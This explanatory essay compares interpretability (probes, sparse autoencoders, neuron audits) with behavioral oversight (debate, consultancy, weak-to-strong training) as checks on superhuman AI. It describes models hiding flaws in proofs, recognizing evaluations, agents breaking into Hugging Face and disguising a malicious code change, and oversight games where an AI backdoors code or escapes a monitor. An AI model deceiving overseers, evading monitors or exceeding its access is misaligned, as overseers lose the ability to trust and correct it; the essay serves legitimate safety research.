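# Will Interpretability or Behavioral Oversight Scale to Superhuman AI First?

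## The two approaches and what scaling first would mean

Interpretability and behavioral oversight are two ways of finding out whether an AI system is doing what people want. Interpretability methods use a model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its internal activity to find out what the model represents and computes. In behavioral oversight, people, other AI systems or both judge a model by its outputs and actions. Both approaches are somewhat useful on current models. Researchers disagree about which, if either, will work in time on models more capable than the people and systems checking them.

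### A result that nobody can check

Suppose a company asks its most capable model for a new encryption scheme. The model returns one with a very long proof that it is secure. The proof relies on constructions that no specialist has seen before, and the cryptographers who read it get lost after the first part. The company must decide whether to adopt the scheme. The proof may contain an honest mistake, or the model may have left a weakness on purpose and written the proof to hide it.

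The case is invented, but it closely resembles real events. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Mathematicians had not confirmed the claims, and expert review of a major result usually takes months or years, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Readers don't have to take the logic of those versions on trust, but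 someone still has to make sure that the formal statement is the one they care about. In the invented case, the encryption proof has no Lean version.

"Superhuman" here means outperforming the best human experts, either in one domain or in nearly all of them. Systems that are superhuman in one domain already exist. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, which models can do and people cannot. Mathematics may be next if the OpenAI results hold up. Nobody has yet shown a system that is superhuman in nearly everything.

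Overseers keep some advantages over a narrow system. They can measure the protein in a laboratory. The alignment researcher Jan Leike points out in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people can see that a chess program won without understanding its strategy. A broadly superhuman system would also be better than its overseers at persuasion and at working out how they check it, so success with narrow systems is weak evidence about broad ones.

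### Interpretability: reading the computation

Interpretability starts from the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and each layer adds to those numbers. Anyone with full access to the model can copy the list at any layer, so the company could record what its model computed while writing each line of the proof, but a customer who sees only the finished text could not.

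A reader can't interpret the raw numbers directly. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, but most don't. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might instead mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". So researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for something, such as a topic or an intention.

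The leading explanation for why single neurons respond to several unrelated things is superposition, the hypothesis that a network packs unrelated features into the same neurons and so uses many more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, so the network can store the extra features with some interference. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this as unproven for large language models, since neurons can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons.

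A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. They collect activations from examples with and without the property, and training finds a direction *w* such that the product *w·h* is high when the activations *h* come from an example with the property and low otherwise. A person can read this score, or an automatic alarm can act on it. The company might train a probe on cases where its model asserted something that it had elsewhere worked out to be false, and then run the probe along the proof. This works only if somebody has thought of the property beforehand and found good examples of it. Even then, the probe only establishes that the information is present in the activations. Researchers must intervene on the activations to find out whether the model uses it.

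A sparse autoencoder needs no such list of properties. It is a second network, trained to split a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. An encoder turns the activations *h* into a longer list *z* that is mostly zeros, and a decoder *D* rebuilds *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalizes bad reconstruction, the second penalizes having many features active, and λ sets the balance. Another AI model usually labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A researcher, or again an AI model, then reads a list of labeled features for each token. In the encryption case, a feature labeled "concealment" might light up in the middle of a lemma.

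If a search of the model's internals finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that has examined 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no mechanism for deception, though the mechanism may be in the other 70%. A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct the activations well using features that the model does not compute with.

The case for interpretability is that two models can give identical answers for different reasons. One may use a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs, and a test of outputs cannot tell them apart unless it includes an input on which their answers differ.

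### Behavioral oversight: judging the output

Behavioral oversight judges a model by its outputs, such as a proof, its answers to follow-up questions, and the actions it takes. These outputs include the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. The judgment may be a rating or a verdict, for example. Sometimes a person uses it to decide what to do, but often a training process uses it as a reward.

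The basic method is human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers train the model toward the kind of answer that rated well. Leike worries that as AI improves, models will take on harder tasks, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably judge will stay roughly the same. He expects human feedback to start failing when the tasks become harder than people can reliably judge. The encryption proof is one such task, and a rater who cannot follow it ends up rating how convincing it looks.

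Scalable oversight is behavioral oversight meant to keep working past the crossing, usually by giving the human judges AI help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions. One is about making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, and the other is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. These are different problems, because overseers can lack the time to review a million routine code changes and lack the ability to check a single proof they don't understand. The same paper finds no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

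Leike is optimistic because evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it. A programmer who would never find a bug in a huge code base can often confirm one when an assistant names the line and an input that breaks it. He plans to apply this in steps, with people judging easy tasks unaided, then using an assistant trained on those tasks to judge harder ones, and so on. He calls knowing when to trust the assistant a core open part of the plan, because the assistant soon has to do work that people cannot check directly. He also grants that cryptography provides exceptions, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. This is worrying for the company because a hidden weakness may likewise be far easier to design than to find.

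In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. If one defends a proof and the other attacks it, the judge does not have to follow the whole proof, because the attacker can point to the single step that fails. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) sets out a formal version in which the debaters exchange a fixed number of arguments and the judge decides whether the transcript establishes the proposed answer. For a suitable class of problems (roughly, those that a fixed number of challenges and replies can settle), the debater who proposed the answer has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is correct. The paper then questions whether this is the right setting, since work of this kind typically assumes that the AI's advantage is computing power, whereas the advantage may lie more in having learned facts about the world that people have not.

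In consultancy, which is debate without the second debater, one model argues for its answer and the judge asks questions. The company is using consultancy when it questions its model about the proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments in which human and AI judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Researchers can score accuracy in such experiments only if they know the answers to the questions, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical.

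Weak-to-strong generalization drops the argument and relies on training. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that it exceeds the supervisor. The hope is reasonable if the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and the labels only have to point toward it. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

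If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the supervisor's labels, the result is 0.5. For the encryption proof, cryptographers would grade proofs they can follow, a strong model would learn from those grades, and the company would rely on the model's grade for the proof the cryptographers cannot follow. The model could learn the cryptographers' mistakes along with their standards. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) warns that weak supervision can be systematically wrong on proofs or code that the supervisor cannot fully verify. It proposes asking weak supervisors for critiques instead of labels, and reports that the critiques improve the strong model.

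### A test for "scales first"

An approach has scaled if it meets a stated reliability, at an affordable cost, on a model more capable than its overseers, including a model that may be adversarial. An adversarial model acts to make its overseers believe something false about it. Whichever approach meets these conditions earlier has scaled first. The claim that an approach has scaled is meaningful only once someone specifies which failures count, what rates of misses and false alarms are acceptable, what the budget is, and which model is tested. An approach that passes on this year's model can fail on next year's, and possibly neither approach will ever pass.

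The test is hard to run when nobody can check the model's work, because then nobody can tell whether the overseers judged it correctly. Leike describes a workaround, which is to plant a subtle flaw in a real answer, show an evaluator either the original or the flawed version, and count how often the evaluator finds the flaw with and without a given kind of help. When he and his colleagues tried a version with summaries, people found more flaws if they had critiques written by a model.

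He offers the method for comparing kinds of AI assistance, but it could in principle also compare the two approaches if one team worked from outputs and debaters and another from activations, with the same budget. A member of his audience raised the good objection that evaluators might detect traces of the tampering instead of the flaw. Interpretability has a further problem, because if someone else plants the flaw, the activations of the model that wrote the original contain no intention to deceive. The interpretability team therefore needs a model that plants the flaw itself. In practice, researchers would have to train a model to do so, and it may not resemble one that came to deceive on its own.

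Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has tentatively suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. He doubts that current research in either approach will reach that level for superintelligent systems. It would also be hard to show that a method had reached it. If the trials are independent, a team would have to catch about 3,000 planted flaws in a row to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, and that confidence would extend only to flaws like the planted ones.

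Lowering the standard for success can change which approach scales first. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a probe catches 80% of planted flaws and adds 1% to the cost of each answer, while debate catches 95% and doubles the cost. If the aim is to catch most flaws at a cost low enough to check every answer, only the probe has scaled. If the aim is to catch at least 90% regardless of cost, only debate has. If the aim is 99.9%, neither has. People who agree on all of these numbers can therefore still disagree about which approach is ahead, because they set different standards.

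False alarms also matter. If one proof in 10,000 has a hidden flaw and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, the company gets about 100 false alarms for every flawed proof.

The answer may also depend on when the check happens. Developers evaluate each model once, before deployment, so evaluation can take a lot of time and resources. Monitoring runs during use, on every output or nearly every output, so each check must use few resources. For auditing during evaluation, Barez and colleagues prioritize the share of real problems found, and list behavioral tests, probes and automated audits by language models as suitable methods. For monitoring, they prioritize scalability and robustness, and list probes, sparse autoencoders and automated searches for the mechanisms behind an output.

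The company could evaluate its model on proofs whose flaws it already knows, and it could monitor the model's activations while it writes the proof that matters. During an evaluation, a model may recognize the test and behave better, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic ran a probe for this during tests of Claude Mythos and found signs that the model recognized a test between 8% and 17% of the time. An evaluation also goes out of date if the developer keeps training the model. Monitoring covers the model in use, but it may not detect harm until the harm has begun.

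With the terms fixed, the bets turn on these questions:

- How fast does the cost of interpreting a model rise as the model grows?
- How much accuracy do overseers lose, even with AI help, as the capability gap between them and the model widens?
- Will models go on reasoning in text that people can read, and will that text reflect what they compute?
- What can either approach do with a concept for which people have no word?
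- Which approach holds up better when the model is working to deceive its overseers?
- Can AI systems take over enough of the research and the checking, soon enough, when they need checking themselves?

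## How the cost of interpretability grows with the model

To interpret a model, researchers record its activations, find units for analyzing them (neurons, features or something else), label each unit, and work out how the units combine to produce behavior. As models grow, the resources needed for these four steps increase at very different rates. They increase slowly for recording, and in proportion to the number of units for labeling. Finding the units seemed impractical in 2024 because of the resources required, though one prominent researcher now argues that the network's own neurons are adequate units. The number of possible combinations grows so fast that checking them all is impossible.

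### Recording the activations

A model computes its activations whenever it runs, so recording them takes little extra computation. It mainly requires storage, and the amount needed grows more slowly than the model does. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, and each layer passes on 1,600 numbers per token. Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba released in 2025, has about 32 billion weights and 64 layers, and each layer passes on 5,120 numbers per token. The newer model is about 20 times as large, but its layers pass on only about four times as many numbers per token in total.

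Recording the activations of every layer of Qwen3-32B over a billion tokens would take about 650 terabytes at two bytes per number. Researchers can avoid most of this storage by recording only a few layers, or by using the activations as the model produces them and then discarding them. Very large models add an engineering problem, because no single machine holds all the weights. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire described how it had collected activations from a trillion-parameter model, so this problem can evidently be solved.

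### Finding the units

In 2024 the leading candidates for units were the features of sparse autoencoders, and two companies tried the method on commercial models.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. For each token, they kept the *k* most active features and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing active features. The reconstruction error fell roughly along a power law as they added features. Each doubling of the dictionary removed about the same fraction of the remaining error, so each further reduction of the same size required adding more features than the one before.

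Gao and colleagues also compared autoencoders across models of different sizes. With *k* fixed, larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly. This discouraging result is the most direct evidence on how this step scales with model size.

The team measured how much the autoencoder missed by replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction and letting the rest of the model run. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Performance rises slowly with computing power, so this does not mean that nine tenths of the model was lost. But AI companies pay a great deal for a tenfold increase in computing power, so the loss is large by their standards. OpenAI thought a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

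At about the same time, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), for which they trained three autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The error again fell along a power law as computing power increased. But about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning that they never activated in a large sample of text, which left about 12 million working features.

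Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the largest autoencoder in "Scaling Monosemanticity" had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept got its own feature depended mostly on how often it came up in the data. The paper estimates that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary of about a billion working features to get its own feature. This is a problem for the company with the encryption proof, because a deliberately hidden weakness in a new kind of cipher must come up much less often than a London borough.

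If the activation has 10,000 numbers, a dictionary of 1 billion features needs 10 trillion weights for its encoder and another 10 trillion for its decoder, and it covers only one layer. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in all the layers with their existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had taken. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Chris Olah, who worked on the project, has raised the possibility that a large fraction of what is inside neural networks is "dark matter" that nobody can observe.

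It isn't clear how many features there are to find. The known problems that Barez and colleagues list include feature splitting, in which a single feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and instability across seeds, in which two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points find different features. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different research teams' maps of a single model also disagreed. If the number of features depends on the dictionary, the share of features found has no fixed denominator. Common quality scores don't resolve this either, because autoencoders can get respectable scores on a network with random weights that has learned nothing.

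### A test of whether the features were useful

An incomplete dictionary could still be useful. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by using probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training set. They compared ordinary probes, which read the whole activation, with probes that could read only a limited number of autoencoder features.

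A probe on a single feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features fitted them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but on other kinds of prompts it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe, which was nearly perfect. The team then trained the autoencoders further on chat data, in case the original training text was the problem, but this closed only about half of the gap.

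They also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This probe, too, did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts. So the autoencoder had lost some of the information about harmful intent, and a better choice of features could not have recovered it. After these results, the team moved much of its effort to other methods. The Astral Codex Ten post describes a similar pattern across the field, where feature maps generally fail to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

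Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reasonably reply that the test favored probes, because Smith and colleagues already had labeled examples, while autoencoders are meant to find concepts nobody has labeled. The team did find one such use. A sparse probe relies on only a few autoencoder features, so people can read them and notice when a dataset contains a misleading pattern. The information lost in reconstruction is harder to defend, because researchers can't use an autoencoder to discover a concept that its reconstruction leaves out.

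### Labeling the units and checking their combinations

In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL. The researchers then had a model predict, from the explanation alone, how active the neuron would be on each token of a text, and scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

Labels in everyday use can be poor. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the label "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle" to a feature on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The feature comes from an autoencoder on layer 32 of Qwen3-32B. It may mix four unrelated things, or the label may miss what they have in common. Flash Lite is small and cheap, and a better model might have produced a better label at a higher price.

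Even so, labeling is affordable. Suppose a model has 1 billion features and labeling each one takes 5,000 tokens, at $1 per million tokens. Labeling them all would take 5 trillion tokens and cost $5 million, a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

The cost of interpretability grows much faster when features have to be checked in combination. A set of *n* features contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1 billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Even if an AI system could check each pair in a single token, which is extremely optimistic, checking them all would cost about $500 billion. Checking every group of three would cost more than 300 million times as much. Doubling the number of features doubles the cost of labeling them, but it quadruples the cost of checking pairs and multiplies the cost of checking groups of three by eight.

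Most pairs probably don't matter, since many features are never active together, and nobody proposes to check them all. Researchers instead start from a single prompt and trace how the features active on it affect each other. If 300 features are active on a token in some layer, they form about 45,000 pairs, and checking them at the prices above would cost less than five cents. But the explanation covers only the prompts someone has traced. The encryption company could trace its model's work on this proof and still not know which combinations might become active on a later task.

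Tracing a single prompt is also harder than the token price suggests. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the result, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. AI agents may do this faster, but someone also has to check their work.

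*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tries to find the combinations without a person choosing the behaviors in advance. It searches Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, for small groups of neurons that support a common computation. It then tests whether each group is necessary, meaning the behavior fails without it, and sufficient, meaning the group can support the behavior without the neurons outside it. Groups of at most 128 neurons, which is under 1% of a layer, pass both tests within at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts.

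The method found thousands of these groups, which handle tasks such as grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic, a real advance on tracing prompts by hand. The other 89.7% of prompts might depend on larger groups, or on small groups that the search missed. Testing within one layer also misses how layers work together, and a plan to hide a flaw in a proof would surely involve more than one layer.

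### Were the neurons readable all along?

Finding the units would take almost no work if neurons were good enough, because every network comes with them. Most of the field had given up on using neurons this way. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used small artificial networks to show that superposition is efficient when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time. As late as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* described a consensus that researchers must move beyond the neuron as a unit and look for an underlying set of sparse features.

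Nick Cammarata helped create that consensus. He co-authored the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which treated neurons as building blocks of vision models, and later started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. That project explained very few neurons. Cammarata had moved to Goodfire by October 15, 2026, when he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In it, he says that he and others had misread the main evidence for superposition.

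A famous example of this evidence is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had considered it a clear case of one neuron representing unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed V shape. Since a common theme is easy to find after the fact, this description needs to work on other images too, and it seems to. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes lower its activation.

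Cammarata's general explanation is recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and can then add things related to those. In his example from a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Unlike in superposition, the things that share a neuron are related, though the relation may be visible only to someone who knows how the neuron developed.

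Another of his examples is a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on apparently random characters in web addresses and on some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both. In cases like this, the neuron looked arbitrary because the observer lacked the tools to read its inputs.

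He then looked at how common such neurons are. In GPT-2 XL, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, whereas his 2023 project had explained only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neurons in Qwen3-32B can take large positive or large negative values, and he calls each direction a pole. Based on a preliminary audit, he estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, though many of these also respond to a few offshoots of it. About 7% combine two jobs that are related to each other, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

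If this is right, the costs are much lower than the earlier estimates. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. At the illustrative prices above, labeling every pole would cost about $16,000, and checking every pair, again at one token each, would cost about $5 million instead of $500 billion. Checking every group of three would still cost about $6 trillion.

Arora, Wu and colleagues independently support a more modest version of the claim in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that the neurons in a model's MLPs (the parts of each layer that process every token separately) are as sparse a set of units as the features of a sparse autoencoder, then traced circuits directly on the neurons. Even if some neurons have more than one meaning, researchers who can describe a behavior about as compactly with neurons as with autoencoder features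 can skip training the autoencoder, the step whose cost looked worst in 2024.

Cammarata goes further and argues that larger models are easier to read. His first reason is that their neurons are narrower, so a person or an AI system can more easily recognize what each one does. His second is that explanations constrain each other, like answers in a crossword, so understanding one neuron helps researchers understand its neighbors. He concludes that it may be easier to understand a whole network than only the parts that matter most for safety. This is nearly the opposite of what the 2024 scaling results suggest.

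His figures of 70% for a small old model and about 90% for a larger new one fit the claim but are weak evidence for it, because the models also differ in age and training data. He also counted neurons in one and poles in the other. A proper test would apply the same audit to several models of different sizes trained in the same way.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It counts "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in independently trained networks, and finds that in trained networks, but not untrained ones, their number follows a power law in model size. The paper explains this with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. Features ranked above a cutoff that depends on the network's size get neurons mostly to themselves, and the rest stay in superposition. If so, Cammarata and the defenders of superposition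 would each be right about some features. Unfortunately, a mechanism that matters only in rare situations would probably rank below the cutoff.

### Replies to Cammarata

The 1.7% and 70% figures measure different things. The 1.7% comes from the 2023 prediction test described above. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites its result, that GPT-4's explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. The 70% figure is based on judgments of whether each neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can meet this standard and fail the older one if it has a clear meaning when it fires strongly but does something else at low levels, which Cammarata allows for. Sampling error is a minor issue, since the margin of error for 70% of 500 neurons is only about four percentage points. Measuring the actual improvement would require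 running the 2023 test again with the new explanations.

Counting poles also makes the Qwen3-32B figure look better than counting neurons would. If one pole of a neuron responds to recipes and the other to contract law, each pole responds to only one subject, even though the neuron responds to two.

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with several meanings. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* explains how people can disagree about the same neuron. Researchers use different criteria for a single meaning, and a unit can meet one but fail another. Depending on the researcher, the unit must fire on a coherent set of inputs, detect a particular concept reliably,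 have a short description, play a single causal role, or be hard to split into smaller parts.

The "do it yourself" neuron shows why the choice matters. Its inputs may well seem coherent to someone who knows its history. But someone who had only the label "iy" would never predict that the neuron fires on "do it yourself", so a label used to forecast what the model will do has to list offshoots like this one. Such a neuron counts as a success under Cammarata's "one main job" standard, but whether it should depends on what the label is for.

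Nanda's other objection, which again concerns combinations, would apply even if every label were perfect. In his deliberately silly example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. A list of what each neuron does would not reveal that plan, just as nobody can tell from a dictionary whether a letter contains a threat.

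Cammarata expects deceptive behavior to have its own detailed structure inside the model, which researchers will find once they have a good enough map of its neurons. He calls the strongest form of his view, that this approach might be most of what the field needs, highly speculative. Nobody has yet used such a map to find a dangerous plan that the researchers didn't already know about, and doing so would test the approach much better than another audit would.

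The neurons that Cammarata audited are also only part of the network. Attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another, needs its own explanation. Dan Balsam is the chief technology officer of Goodfire, Cammarata's company. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects researchers to need one other method for attention and another for the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds.

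If 2–4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B are not understood, about 65,000 to 130,000 poles remain unexplained. The groups of neurons that passed the tests in Llama-3.1-8B had at most 128 members, so the unexplained part is easily large enough to contain a mechanism worth knowing about.

Labels may also go out of date. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that a programming model's behavior settles while the neurons that produce it keep changing. If frontier models are similar, developers would have to redo some of the labeling each time they trained a model further.

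Cammarata promised a companion paper with the technical details, including the results for Kimi K3. It does not seem to have come out by early November 2026. *Representational drift in a code model* and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, both from that month, cite the essay instead. Van Rooyen (2026) reported on November 6 in *AI's black box may not be so black after all* that South African experts regard the findings as unverified. The reinterpretation of individual neurons is convincing, partly because anyone with the model can check it, but the percentages deserve less trust until others can repeat the audit.

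### Why probes stay cheap

Probes avoid nearly all of this work, because researchers don't have to find the model's units, label them or work out how they combine. A probe on one layer of Qwen3-32B is a list of 5,120 weights. Applying it takes about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model itself uses about 64 billion. In the simplest version, researchers average the activations over many examples of a concept and use the result as the direction to look for, which requires no training.

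The compute needed to run a probe also grows slowly with the size of the model. GPT-2 XL would need 1,600 weights for the same job, so a model 20 times as large needs a probe only about three times as large. Most of the work is in collecting examples to train the probe, and this may get harder as models improve. People can easily collect prompts with harmful intent, but they would find it much harder to collect proofs in which a superhuman mathematician has hidden a flaw.

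Probes take little compute because each one tests for a single thing and ignores the rest of the model. Cammarata sees this narrowness as a reason to map the network first and then measure what researchers care about. He thinks "deception" is a useful first idea but too fuzzy to extract directly from a mass of unexplained neurons. If mapping is harder than he expects, probes may be the only kind of interpretability that developers have enough compute to run on everything a model writes. The encryption company could run 1,000 probes on every token of its proof with less than a thousandth of the compute needed to generate it, but the probes would test only for the 1,000 things its staff had thought of beforehand.

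## How behavioral oversight weakens as the capability gap grows

Behavioral oversight gets harder as models become more capable. Size alone doesn't make it harder, because people can judge a model's proof without knowing how many weights the model has. A more capable model's work can be too difficult for overseers to judge, and there can also be too much of it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) credits the distinction between these two problems to the International AI Safety Report, which describes how people could lose control of a non-hostile agent because its decisions had become too complex or too numerous to oversee.

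Extra reviewers can help when there is too much work to check, but they help much less when the work is too hard for them to follow. If a hundred cryptographers all get lost after the first part of a proof, none of them has checked the rest.

### Too much to read

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had to read more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had sent each other, as well as about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long. At 300 tokens a minute,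 a person would need about 36 working years to read the transcripts, even if they averaged only a million tokens each.

The reviewers gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents often managed sub-agents. They picked out a small number of passages for the reviewers to read and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The reviewers tried to spot-check this analysis, but they needed a lot of context to understand even a short message.

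Some of the analysis agents' work was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one write-up did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious code change under an innocent description. METR could not rule out that its AI reviewers had deliberately misled it, since some of the agents in the incident ran on the same model as the reviewers.

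Even so, METR thinks a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. The help made the volume of evidence manageable, but the reviewers still had to decide how far to trust summaries of evidence they had no time to read.

Sampling avoids this problem for some questions. The reviewers picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. But random samples often miss rare events. If only ten of the 70,000 messages had revealed a serious plan, someone who read 700 at random would have had about a 10% chance of seeing any of them.

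*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI work is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before models produce work that experts can't understand. The paper cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, it finds that the amount of code has risen while human review comments per line have fallen. Comments are a crude measure of attention, since a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to say. But the paper also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

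### Measuring the effect of a capability gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies the difficulty of oversight using games that have a clear winner. AI models play both the overseer and the attacker trying to get past it.

The results are in Elo points, which come from chess. If the attacker's rating is *A* and the overseer's is *O*, the overseer's chance of winning is

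1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, one 400 points behind wins 9%, and one 800 points behind wins 1%.

Each model has a general rating and separate ratings for how well it oversees and attacks in each game. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The capability gap is the attacker's general rating minus the overseer's, and the question is how much of it carries over to the game.

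Engels and colleagues expect the relationship to have three parts. Below some general rating *g*₁, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above some higher rating *g*₂, it already plays as well as anyone can. In between, its rating in the game rises in a straight line:

game rating = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁)

where *E*₁ is the lowest game rating, *g* is the general rating, and α is the number of game points that a model gains for each general point.

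"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tests its framework on a simple counting game. Two players start at zero and take turns adding between 1 and 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. The weakest models all did badly, performance rose steadily with capability among the middle ones, and it levelled off among the best, which had found the winning strategy. A curve with this shape fitted the results reasonably well, though some of the weaker models were off it.

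The four oversight games were more complicated:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which of the six players is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are the overseers.
- In debate, the debaters have three rounds, and the judge is the overseer.
- In backdoor code, the attacker changes a working program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output on one input of the attacker's choice. The overseer has to say whether the program contains a backdoor.
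- In wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the AI got out.

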